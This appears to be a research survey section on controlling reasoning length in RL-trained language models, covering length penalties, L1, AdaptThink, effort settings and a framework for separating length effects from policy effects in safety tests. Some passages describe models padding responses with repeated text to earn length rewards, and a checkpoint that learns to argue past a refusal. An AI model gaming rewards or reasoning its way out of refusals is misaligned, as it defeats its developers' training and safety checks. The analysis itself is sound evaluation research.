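The flat length penalty looked like a good trade-off at step 400, but by the end of training the model was writing a tenth as much text as it originally had and its accuracy had fallen 21 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to applying the penalty to wrong answers. When every response in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes their rewards, and GRPO's normalization turns even a tiny penalty into full-sized advantages for the short ones. The model then learns to give short wrong answers to the problems that need the most work. In groups with both right and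 wrong answers, the penalty adds a weaker but steady pressure toward shorter responses.

They overstate the problem by describing these advantages as growing without limit when lengths converge. A normalized advantage in a group of 16 can't exceed about 3.9. The problem is that the advantages don't shrink as the differences in length do.

One of the two runs that gave a bonus only for correct answers also collapsed, so leaving wrong answers out of the penalty wasn't enough. Arora and Zanette's calculation showed the same weakness in groups where every answer is correct. Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, which also rewards brevity only in correct answers but measures length against a moving average and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It nearly halved the length that correctness-only training produced, at almost the same accuracy. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, however,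 accuracy fell from 78.4% before training to 74.6% after.

These results come from one small model and very few repeated runs. Lee and colleagues also report that every setting with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, even with a weight of 0.01. However, their printed formula for the small-weight runs rewards longer wrong answers, which contradicts their description of it. The flat-penalty run doesn't have this ambiguity. Xiang and colleagues' reward penalizes wrong answers too and did no visible damage, but they stopped training after 100 steps, when the flat-penalty run would also have looked healthy.

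The same normalization may explain why ALP works with a tiny coefficient. Xiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0000001, so an extra 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by at most 0.0001. That is negligible next to a correctness reward of 1, but when every response in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$.

### One recipe at many lengths

Nohara and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison of these methods. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Every run used DAPO's recipe and mathematics problems, with 64 prompts per step, 16 responses per prompt and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Every run lasted 480 steps for the first model, 180 for the second and 320 for the third.

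They then varied the strength of the penalty. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they tried Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP, and DRPO, a method that gives shorter correct responses more weight without discouraging any correct response. For the other two models, they compared ALP at several strengths with unpenalized training. They also trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems, with and without ALP.

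Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed this pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks, with all three penalties, and on two programming benchmarks. The clearest case for Qwen3-4B-Base was AIME 2024, where the best ALP run scored 24.7% with about half the tokens of the unpenalized run, which scored 19.5%.

The optimum depends on the model and the test. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalized run matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized run. On AIME 2025, however, the model's accuracy rose steadily with length, from 27.4% to 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy also rose throughout. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the policies with the longest outputs were not long enough for accuracy to start falling on these problems, the hardest of the four sets.

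Truncation doesn't explain the decline elsewhere. The pattern remained when the evaluation limit for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, and most of the responses that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one.

GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization), a filter for short responses from *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), backfired in runs by Nohara and colleagues. It seemed to work early in training only because the software averaged lengths after the filter had removed the long responses. They tried only the simplest version, on two models, so their result doesn't cover the version that selects responses by reward per token, which would favor short correct answers over short wrong ones. One ALP run, at $\beta = 0.0001$, became unstable and failed, although a second run with the same settings finished normally.

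### Mode accuracy and dispersion

Nohara and colleagues use two measures to explain why the most common answer, the mode, can improve while single responses get worse. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the mode is correct, whereas ordinary accuracy is the share of individual samples that are correct. "Mode leakage" measures dispersion as the average share of samples that give a different answer from the mode.

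A made-up example with two problems and ten samples of each shows how the measures can diverge.

| Policy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 9 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 5 with the same wrong answer, 2 with others | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Long reasoning | 6 right, 4 with different wrong answers | 5 right, 5 with different wrong answers | 55% | 100% | 45% |

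The longer-reasoning policy has found the right answer to problem 2 more often than any other answer, so a majority vote would now get both problems right. Its individual responses are less reliable, because more of them wander off to answers of their own. In general,

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{mode accuracy} - D + E,$$

where $D$ is the share of all samples that miss a correct mode, and $E$ is the share that are right although the mode is wrong. For the long policy, $D$ is 45% and $E$ is zero. Accuracy falls when $D$ grows faster than mode accuracy, or when $E$ shrinks as fewer problems have a wrong mode.

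In the actual runs, leakage kept rising with length for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500. For the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best accuracy and higher on either side. When reasoning was very short, answers scattered because the model hadn't settled on one. When it was very long, they scattered around the most common answer, which was correct more often than before.

Whether reasoning is too long therefore depends on how someone uses the model. A user who reads one response does best with a length near the peak in ordinary accuracy, while a system that takes a vote among many responses may gain from longer reasoning. The measures describe how single-response accuracy and voting accuracy diverge, but they don't identify why long responses reach varied answers.

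### What matched runs hold fixed

Runs like these hold the starting weights, data, recipe and number of training steps constant, and they show that these factors alone don't determine reasoning length. They don't hold RL compute constant, because a length penalty mostly removes text that the model would otherwise have generated during training. Qwen3-4B-Base's 320 steps used 327,680 rollouts, not counting those that the recipe discards, so each additional 1,000 tokens of average rollout length added about 330 million generated tokens to the run.

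Nohara and colleagues tested whether heavily penalized runs did poorly because shorter rollouts gave the policy less text to learn from. They compared runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after 576 GPU-hours instead of after equal steps. By then, the heavily penalized runs had completed more steps than the others but still scored below those with intermediate lengths, so too little training compute doesn't explain their poor results. Experimenters can rarely match both steps and compute when rollout lengths differ.

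The learned weights also differ, because each penalty rewards different responses. The sweep shows which lengths went with the best policies, but it doesn't measure what the unpenalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base would have scored on AIME 2024 if stopped at about 6,600 tokens, the average length of the best penalized version.

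## Models that follow or choose a reasoning length

A length penalty trains one typical reasoning length into a model, so comparing five lengths requires training five models. Other training methods make length adjustable within a single model. In length-controlled RL, the model learns to meet a length given in the prompt. In adaptive-length training, the model learns to choose how much to reason on each problem, or whether to reason at all.

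### Asking for a number of tokens

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) reports that reasoning models largely ignore a token budget in the prompt unless their training included such instructions. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) had already shown that RL can teach a model to follow a requested length.

They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, the small mathematics model that also appears in the experiments with caps and penalties. To each training problem they added the instruction "Think for $n$ tokens", with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for a response of $\ell$ tokens was

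$$r = c - \alpha\,|n - \ell|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, whether it is too long or too short. A correct answer still earns more than a wrong answer of exactly the right length, unless it misses by more than 3,333 tokens.

Under the covariance rule, this is a constant reward or penalty per token, depending on the prompt. If all of the model's responses to a problem exceed the target, each further token lowers the reward by 0.0003 and training pushes length down. If they all fall short, each further token raises the reward by 0.0003 and training pushes length up. Because the targets are random, a policy can do well on all of them only by making its length depend on the number in the prompt.

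Aggarwal and Welleck trained this version, L1-Exact, for 700 steps of GRPO. They then trained it for another 120 steps to treat the number as a maximum, with the reward

$$r = c \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where the clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. They called the result L1-Max. The table compares the two rewards for a target of 2,000 tokens, with the same $\alpha$ in both.

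| Response length | L1-Exact, correct | L1-Exact, wrong | L1-Max, correct | L1-Max, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

L1-Max's reward enforces a length limit and also penalizes length in correct answers, which earn more the further they fall below the target.

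On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target, but in that average, responses that were too long offset responses that were too short. The root-mean-square error, in which these errors don't cancel, was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the longer targets. Length control was less precise on subjects outside the training data, with an average error of 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The larger errors came mainly at the longer targets on tests like MMLU, where the extra reasoning was mostly unnecessary.

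Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of length. On AIME 2025, L1-Exact scored 12.3% with a target of 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a longer one. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning off at the limit or adds the word "Wait" to prolong it. L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate at targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with about 816 tokens, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with about 840. Because the lengths were nearly equal, L1's advantage comes from its training in mathematics rather than longer reasoning.

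These results are from early 2025 and cover one small model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues have since applied the L1 reward to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Control over length was again loose outside mathematics. Olmo3-7B averaged only about 1,000 tokens on their decision-making tasks when the target was 3,000.

The token limit used in training may also restrict which target lengths are useful. Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 with at most 4,000 tokens of context, and expected that training with more would let it match a version of DeepScaleR trained with 24,000. Results from Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that asking for longer reasoning in the prompt wouldn't be enough. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and no length instruction. On AIME problems with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained model used about 5,000, compared with 27,000 for the original model,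 and scored 30 points lower. When they removed its answers and added "Wait" up to four times, its accuracy at that limit didn't improve.

*CODA* (2026) retrained L1 with targets of up to 10,000 tokens and the same $\alpha$. Over that range, a correct answer can miss its target by 5,000 tokens and incur a penalty of 1.5, which is larger than the reward for being correct. The paper also points out that L1 needs the user to supply the target length, and users often can't tell in advance how much reasoning a problem needs.

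### Learning whether to think

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained models to decide whether to reason before answering, the simplest form of this choice. A model skips its reasoning if the first token it writes is the marker that closes the chain of thought. In a preliminary test on MATH500, they forced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to skip its reasoning. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, it was about as accurate as usual and wrote much less.

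Their training gives a small bonus, $\delta$, for skipping. The advantage of a response is

$$A = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{skips reasoning}] + r - \bar r_{\text{ref}},$$

where $r$ is 1 or 0 for correctness and $\bar r_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average reward on the same problem. With $\delta = 0.05$, training favors skipping when it costs less than five points of accuracy. If a model solves a problem 92% of the time with reasoning and 90% without, it learns to skip. If it solves it only 80% of the time without, it learns to reason.

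The original models almost never skip reasoning, so ordinary sampling would produce almost no examples for the bonus to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the rollouts to begin with the closing marker and the other half with an ordinary opening word, and adjusted the loss to account for the forced choice. The table shows each model before and after training.

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 1.5B skips | 7B accuracy | 7B length | 7B skips |
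|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% → 83.1% | 978 → 480 | 86.9% | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
| MATH500 | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 76.8% | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% → 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 40.4% | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |

Both models skipped more often on easier tests. With a bonus of $\delta = 0.05$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's length fell by an average of 53% and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The bonus didn't cause the gain in accuracy, since accuracy rose by 5.5 points with $\delta = 0$. In that setting, length fell by 33% and the model still skipped on half of the MATH500 problems. The bonus therefore reduced length further but made the accuracy gain about three points smaller.

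*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a model to open each response with a marker for either short or long reasoning. Within 120 updates of plain GRPO, the model had almost stopped choosing long reasoning. This happened because GRPO divides each token's weight by the length of the response, so the marker had much less weight in a long response than in a short one. Giving the marker its own fixed weight prevented this. The trained model used long reasoning on every AIME problem, 52% of MATH-500 problems and 13% of GSM8K problems.

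### Estimating whether more reasoning helps

Methods that save reasoning for hard problems assume that those problems benefit from it. He and colleagues found that length mattered mainly on problems of medium difficulty. They also tested rewards that push length in one direction regardless of the problem. They trained three Qwen3 models with a reward of $c - \ell/\ell_{\max}$, which favors short responses, or $c + \ell/\ell_{\max}$, which favors long ones, where the maximum length $\ell_{\max}$ was 6,144 tokens.

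Rewarding brevity shortened Qwen3-4B's responses at first, but their average length later rose. Correct responses kept getting shorter while wrong ones got longer, and fewer responses reached a readable answer. He and colleagues conjecture that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to carry a solution to the end. GRPO's division by length may also have contributed, but they didn't test this. The effect depended on the model. Qwen3-1.7B's length collapsed after about 35 steps, and Qwen3-8B's stayed low with only a slight rise near the end.

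Rewarding length quickly drove responses toward the length limit. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share that reached an answer fell to about 35%, while accuracy among those answers hardly changed. Phrases that suggest repeated reasoning became more common as responses grew. Such phrases can also mark useful checking, so He and colleagues compared their frequency early and late in training and read examples, which included nearly identical paragraphs. The repetition is unsurprising because a wrong response that fills the limit earns a reward of 1, as much as a correct response with almost no reasoning, and repeating text is an easy way to fill it.

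Their alternative, CARE, chooses the direction separately for each question. It sorts 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

$$r = c + d\,\frac{\ell}{\ell_{\max}},$$

where $d$ is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie. If six of the shorter responses and three of the longer ones are correct, $d$ is −1 and the question carries a length penalty. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, $d$ is 0, so CARE avoids the groups in which normalization turns a tiny length penalty into a strong one.

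| Model | Before training | Correctness only | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 | 42.3%, 9,862 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 | 58.8%, 8,292 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Most of the shortening also occurred with the plain correctness reward. CARE reduced length by a further 8% to 11% and raised accuracy by one to three points.

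The sign of $d$ is a rough estimate of the sign of the covariance between correctness and length, so CARE mostly strengthens the effect that the correctness reward already has on length. The estimate is also noisy. When He and colleagues recomputed it from a random eight of the 16 rollouts, it matched the full group's direction only about three-quarters of the time, excluding ties in the full group. It also doesn't establish that changing the length would help. If many long responses are wrong because of an early mistake, as Wang and colleagues' experiments suggested, the shorter half would be more accurate even if brevity itself didn't improve accuracy.

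### Effort settings and hybrid modes

Many released models let the user choose how much the model reasons. A hybrid model can answer with or without a chain of thought, using the same weights. In mid-2025, Zhu and Li listed hybrid or adaptive models from Anthropic, Alibaba, Nvidia, ByteDance and Tencent, among others. An effort setting offers several levels of reasoning, usually with names instead of token counts.

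OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models trained to follow a reasoning level given in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. A line such as "Reasoning: low" sets one of three levels, and higher levels make the chain of thought longer on average.

Other developers have taught the same skill in different ways:

- *K2-V2* (2025) used imitation. Its developers generated examples at three effort levels with gpt-oss-120b and gave each level its own marker to open the reasoning. Lengths were fairly steady at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort.
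- The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes imitation followed by RL that includes training in length control.
- *KAT-V1* (2025) describes training a model first to obey markers that turn reasoning on or off, and later to choose for itself.
- ByteDance's Seed-OSS works with a token budget, and *HRBench* (2026) describes a marker that the model can use to track its progress.

DeepSeek's V4 models have three modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports benchmark results for each. For Think Max, vLLM's usage guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, recommends allowing at least 384,000 tokens of context to avoid cutting responses off. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a numerical scale instead. A prompt reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) sets effort to 75 on a scale from 1 to 100 and states that higher values mean more thorough reasoning.

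Extra reasoning effort can improve accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 82.5% of 160 items correctly at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the one-third of items that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2%.

A model may still reason when its reasoning is turned off. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) set gpt-oss-20b's effort to "none", which isn't one of its three trained levels, and the model wrote a chain of thought in all 1,000 cases. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that the supposedly direct answers of hybrid models contained words used for checking and reconsidering. A revised training recipe cut the average direct answer on MMLU-STEM from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. Much of the accuracy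 without "thinking" may therefore have come from reasoning written in the answer itself.

### Why effort is not a pure measure of length

Effort settings let researchers vary reasoning length without changing a model's weights, but they may also change the style, caution and method of its responses. The setting is part of the prompt, and training has taught the model to respond to it, so the model draws its responses from different distributions at low and high effort. If a developer's training examples of refusing dangerous requests were mostly at high effort, for instance, the model might refuse less often at low effort even when its chains of thought were equally long.

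The setting may also add instructions. According to a copy of DeepSeek's model card in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, Think Max uses a special system prompt, so both the instructions and the reasoning length differ when Think High is compared with Think Max.

Even L1, whose instruction specifies only a number of tokens, reasons differently at different targets. Relative to the amount of text, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token outputs, while most words associated with exploring alternatives were less frequent. In one example from Aggarwal and Welleck, L1 made an addition error and gave a wrong answer when its target was 512 tokens, but added the same numbers correctly and checked the result when its target was 3,600.

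An effort label doesn't guarantee a particular length over time, either. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reran 20 prompts through DeepSeek's online service with the same model name and settings. The chains of thought were four to five times shorter on every problem, because DeepSeek had changed the model behind the name. The paper left out the later runs because they came from a different model.

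Researchers can avoid hidden changes of this kind by training their own length-controlled model, but that training changes the policy too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' settings included L1 and two other ways of shortening reasoning, and in most settings the trained models answered repeated questions less consistently than the originals did. A length-controlled model may therefore behave differently at 3,000 tokens than the original model would have at the same length.

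## Telling a length effect from a policy effect

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of average reasoning length over successive checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) in its RL runs. The paper suggests using this trend to predict the gain from a given increase in tokens. The prediction may hold if the extra tokens come from more training of the same kind, but not necessarily if someone makes a single checkpoint write more.

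### Three quantities

Suppose an early checkpoint normally reasons for $\ell_0$ tokens and a late one for $\ell_1$. Let $B_0(\ell)$ and $B_1(\ell)$ be how often the early and late checkpoints show some behaviour when they reason for $\ell$ tokens.

- The total change is $B_1(\ell_1) - B_0(\ell_0)$, the difference between the two checkpoints as people would normally use them.
- The length effect is $B_k(\ell_1) - B_k(\ell_0)$, where the weights stay the same ($k$ is 0 or 1) and only the reasoning length changes.
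- The policy effect is $B_1(\ell) - B_0(\ell)$, where the length stays the same and the weights change.

The policy effect covers every effect of the changed weights except the change in reasoning length. It includes changes in the content of the chain of thought and in how the model gets from there to an answer. It also includes the effect of any fine-tuning on written examples between the two checkpoints.

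The total change splits into a length effect and a policy effect in two ways:

$$B_1(\ell_1) - B_0(\ell_0) = \underbrace{[B_0(\ell_1) - B_0(\ell_0)]}_{\text{length, early weights}} + \underbrace{[B_1(\ell_1) - B_0(\ell_1)]}_{\text{policy, long reasoning}}$$

$$\phantom{B_1(\ell_1) - B_0(\ell_0)} = \underbrace{[B_1(\ell_0) - B_0(\ell_0)]}_{\text{policy, short reasoning}} + \underbrace{[B_1(\ell_1) - B_1(\ell_0)]}_{\text{length, late weights}}.$$

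Ord's split of Claude Sonnet 3.7's gains took the second form.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They give the share of harmful requests that each checkpoint complies with at two reasoning lengths.

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Late checkpoint | 22% | 24% | +2 points |
| Policy effect | +12 points | +12 points | |

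If the early checkpoint normally writes 1,000 tokens and the late one 4,000, ordinary testing measures only the 10% and 24% rates of harmful compliance. The other two cells show that 12 points of this 14-point increase come from the policy. Without them, someone might attribute the whole increase to longer reasoning. Limiting the late checkpoint to 1,000 tokens would reduce harmful compliance only to 22%.

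A small length effect takes many samples to detect. With 1,000 independent responses per cell, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 12% is about 1.4 points, so a test of that size couldn't reliably distinguish the 2-point effect from zero, though it would easily detect the 12-point policy effect.

The two middle cells could instead show the early checkpoint complying 10% of the time with long reasoning and the late checkpoint complying 12% of the time with short reasoning.

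| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Late checkpoint | 12% | 24% | +12 points |
| Policy effect | +2 points | +14 points | |

The total is still 14 points, but the split depends on the order of the steps. Lengthening the reasoning before changing the weights attributes all 14 points to the policy, while changing the weights first attributes 2 points to the policy and 12 to length. This could happen if training had taught the model to argue its way past a refusal, which takes more than 1,000 tokens.

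Which order to use depends on what a developer wants to know. To decide whether to limit the late model's reasoning, a developer needs the length effect at the late weights, where a limit would remove 12 points. The length effect at the early weights is zero, so longer reasoning would not have made the early model unsafe. Averaging the two orders gives 6 points for length and 8 for the policy, but no change a developer could make to either checkpoint would produce those numbers.

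### Mediation and a real four-cell test

Statisticians call this problem mediation, because part of the effect of a treatment (here, training) passes through an intermediate variable (length). *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the rest of the effect. A controlled direct effect holds the intermediate variable at one level for everyone. A natural direct effect holds it at the level each case would have had without the treatment. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) credits the natural direct effect to Judea Pearl and, in an earlier form, to Robins and Greenland.

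In a test of reasoning models, the controlled version might hold both checkpoints to 1,000 tokens on every prompt, which would cut off the reasoning on hard prompts and pad it on trivial ones. The natural version would give the late checkpoint the length that the early checkpoint normally uses on each prompt. The two versions can give different results whenever the policy effect depends on length, as in the second example.

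Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, filled in all four cells for accuracy in mathematics, using a measure of "thinking engagement" in place of length. They trained three hybrid models only with thinking switched off. To measure engagement, they took the average difference between a model's internal activations in its two modes and checked how far a response lay along that direction. They filled one of the missing cells by adding this difference to the original model's activations, and the other by subtracting the shift that training had caused from the trained model's activations.

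Nine trained checkpoints had become more accurate while moving toward the thinking mode. Undoing that movement removed 42% to 79% of each checkpoint's accuracy gain. The two orders agreed fairly well, and their contributions differed by 2.6 accuracy points on average. The experiment shows that a four-cell design is practical, but not that behaviour on harmful requests would separate into contributions as clearly. It also doesn't isolate length, because changing the activations changed the style of the reasoning as well as the number of tokens.

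### The available tools

No available method changes only the number of tokens. The table lists what each one keeps constant and what it disturbs.

| Tool | Holds fixed | Disturbs | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Weights, prompt and text before the cut | Forces an answer from unfinished reasoning | Length effect |
| Forced continuation | Weights, prompt and text before the model tried to stop | Adds a word and takes the model past its usual stopping point | Length effect |
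| Effort setting or requested budget | Weights and question | Changes the instructions, and perhaps style and caution | Length effect, mixed with the instruction's effect |
| Natural variation between samples | Weights and prompt | Changes nothing, but the cause of a long sample may also affect its answer | Association between length and behaviour |
| Checkpoints at matched length | Length, approximately | Leaves an unusual selection of prompts and samples | Policy effect |
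| Length-penalized runs | Starting weights, data and recipe | Produces different weights in each run | Both effects together |
| One model's reasoning given to another | The whole chain of thought | Makes the second model answer from text it might never write | Policy effect on the final answer |

### Cutting reasoning short and forcing it on

Truncation and forced continuation make up budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked examples to produce the reasoning model s1-32B, then used software to control the length of its reasoning during generation. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and usually adds "Wait", after which the model continues.

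Forcing s1-32B to continue raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. The gains levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

The result also depends on the inserted word. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end marker twice and compared four ways of continuing.

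| Continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model stops normally) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked twice, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The differences are small, but they suggest that "Wait" acts partly as an instruction to reconsider. This matters more in a safety test, where the word may lead a model to reconsider a refusal it has just decided on, or to re-examine the danger after it has decided to comply. Researchers who report only the number of tokens would count either change as a length effect.

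*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two versions of the procedure. One adds "Wait" a set number of times, and the other keeps adding it until the chain of thought reaches an exact token count. The exact count makes lengths comparable across prompts, but the number of added words then depends on how early the model would otherwise have stopped.

Truncation inserts less foreign text, and everything before the cut is reasoning the model would have written anyway. But reasoning cut off at 1,000 tokens differs from reasoning written to finish in 1,000. If the model's reasoning usually addresses the danger of a request near the end, truncation removes that step. A curve that rises with length may then measure the damage from stopping early. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) concluded that the improvement with length attributed to budget forcing came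 mainly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting reasoning short. Lengthening it had inconsistent results. For example, s1's performance rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth.

Truncation can also bias the estimate of the policy effect. Suppose an experimenter cuts the late checkpoint off at 1,000 tokens and compares it with the early checkpoint, which normally finishes at about that length. Only the late checkpoint has to answer from unfinished reasoning, so the difference combines the policy effect with the damage from truncation. Cutting both off at 500 tokens would be fairer, though those tokens may still be a smaller share of the late checkpoint's full reasoning.

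In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) applied budget forcing to safety tests of open reasoning models, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. This measures the length effect for each model at one set of weights. Measuring a policy effect would require the same tests on an earlier checkpoint. Long reasoning is usually the hardest condition to test there, because a model that has never learned to use 4,000 tokens may simply repeat itself when forced to write that many.

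### Requested lengths and natural variation

Effort settings and requested budgets let the model plan for its reasoning length, which avoids the abrupt cut, but the request may change more than length. It may also change length less than expected. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found only a modest positive correlation between the requested budget and the length of the reasoning, so they plotted results against the average length the models produced at each budget.

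The same setting can also produce different lengths at different checkpoints. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with RL while the explicit thinking mode was off throughout. The model's responses with thinking off still grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens as its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, so turning thinking off at both checkpoints would not hold length constant.

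Length can also be studied without special instructions, because repeated samples from one policy naturally differ in length. Comparing samples within each prompt prevents the false patterns that come from pooling easy and hard prompts. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this with 16 samples per question. Gema and colleagues drew five responses to each question, ranked them by length and averaged accuracy at each rank, so that every question counted equally in each average.

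The remaining problem is that the model's own reasoning determines the length. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by sampling from s1-32B until every response fit under a limit, without interfering in the reasoning. Getting under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 tries per response. Accuracy went down as they relaxed the limit, whereas it had gone up with budget forcing on the same weights and problems. Like Wang and colleagues, they explain that the long samples tend to be the ones in which the model had made mistakes.

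Safety tests may have a similar problem if a model decides whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that, before a model wrote any reasoning, a trained classifier could largely predict from its internal state whether it would refuse. If a model then writes a long plan when it is going to comply but stops quickly when it is going to refuse, long reasoning will be correlated with compliance without causing it.

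Varying the requested length can therefore give different results from comparing responses of naturally different lengths, even for the same model. Gema and colleagues asked simple counting questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, and added irrelevant mathematics. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest. Accuracy showed no such decline when they varied the requested budget. The longest natural responses may have been the ones in which R1 had already become distracted.

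### Why matching on length can mislead

A researcher might estimate a policy effect by comparing outputs of similar length from an early and a late checkpoint, but those outputs may be responses to very different prompts. In another invented example, half the prompts are plainly harmful and half are ambiguous. Both checkpoints comply with 5% of the plainly harmful prompts and 40% of the ambiguous ones at every reasoning length, so training has had no effect on compliance.

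| | Early length | Late length | Compliance, both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful prompts | 1,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 5% |
| Ambiguous prompts | 2,500 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 40% |

At 2,500 tokens, all of the early checkpoint's outputs answer ambiguous prompts, while all of the late checkpoint's answer plain ones. The matched comparison shows 40% compliance before training and 5% after, but this apparent 35-point improvement is due entirely to the difference in prompts.

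Comparing the checkpoints on the same prompts removes this error but may leave few responses of matching length. If the early checkpoint nearly always uses 1,000 tokens on a prompt, its rare 2,500-token response probably contains something unusual, such as a long hesitation, whereas that length is typical for the late checkpoint. Forcing the early checkpoint to write 2,500 tokens would avoid selecting for unusual responses, but would put the model in a situation its training may never have included.

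### Two precedents from chat models

Earlier work on chat models faced a similar problem with the length of final answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They sorted answers from before and after RL into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured the rise in reward within each bucket. They then averaged these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, to get the gain that isn't due to longer answers, which amounts to a policy effect averaged over many lengths.

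On WebGPT, a set of general questions, this within-bucket gain was 0.02 out of a total of 0.82, or about 2%. The share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. WebGPT answers had grown from an average of 100 tokens to 230, so the old and new answers overlapped little in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore added a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers closer to their original length, and the within-bucket share was 15%. The buckets pool answers to different prompts, so these estimates could still contain the selection error described above.

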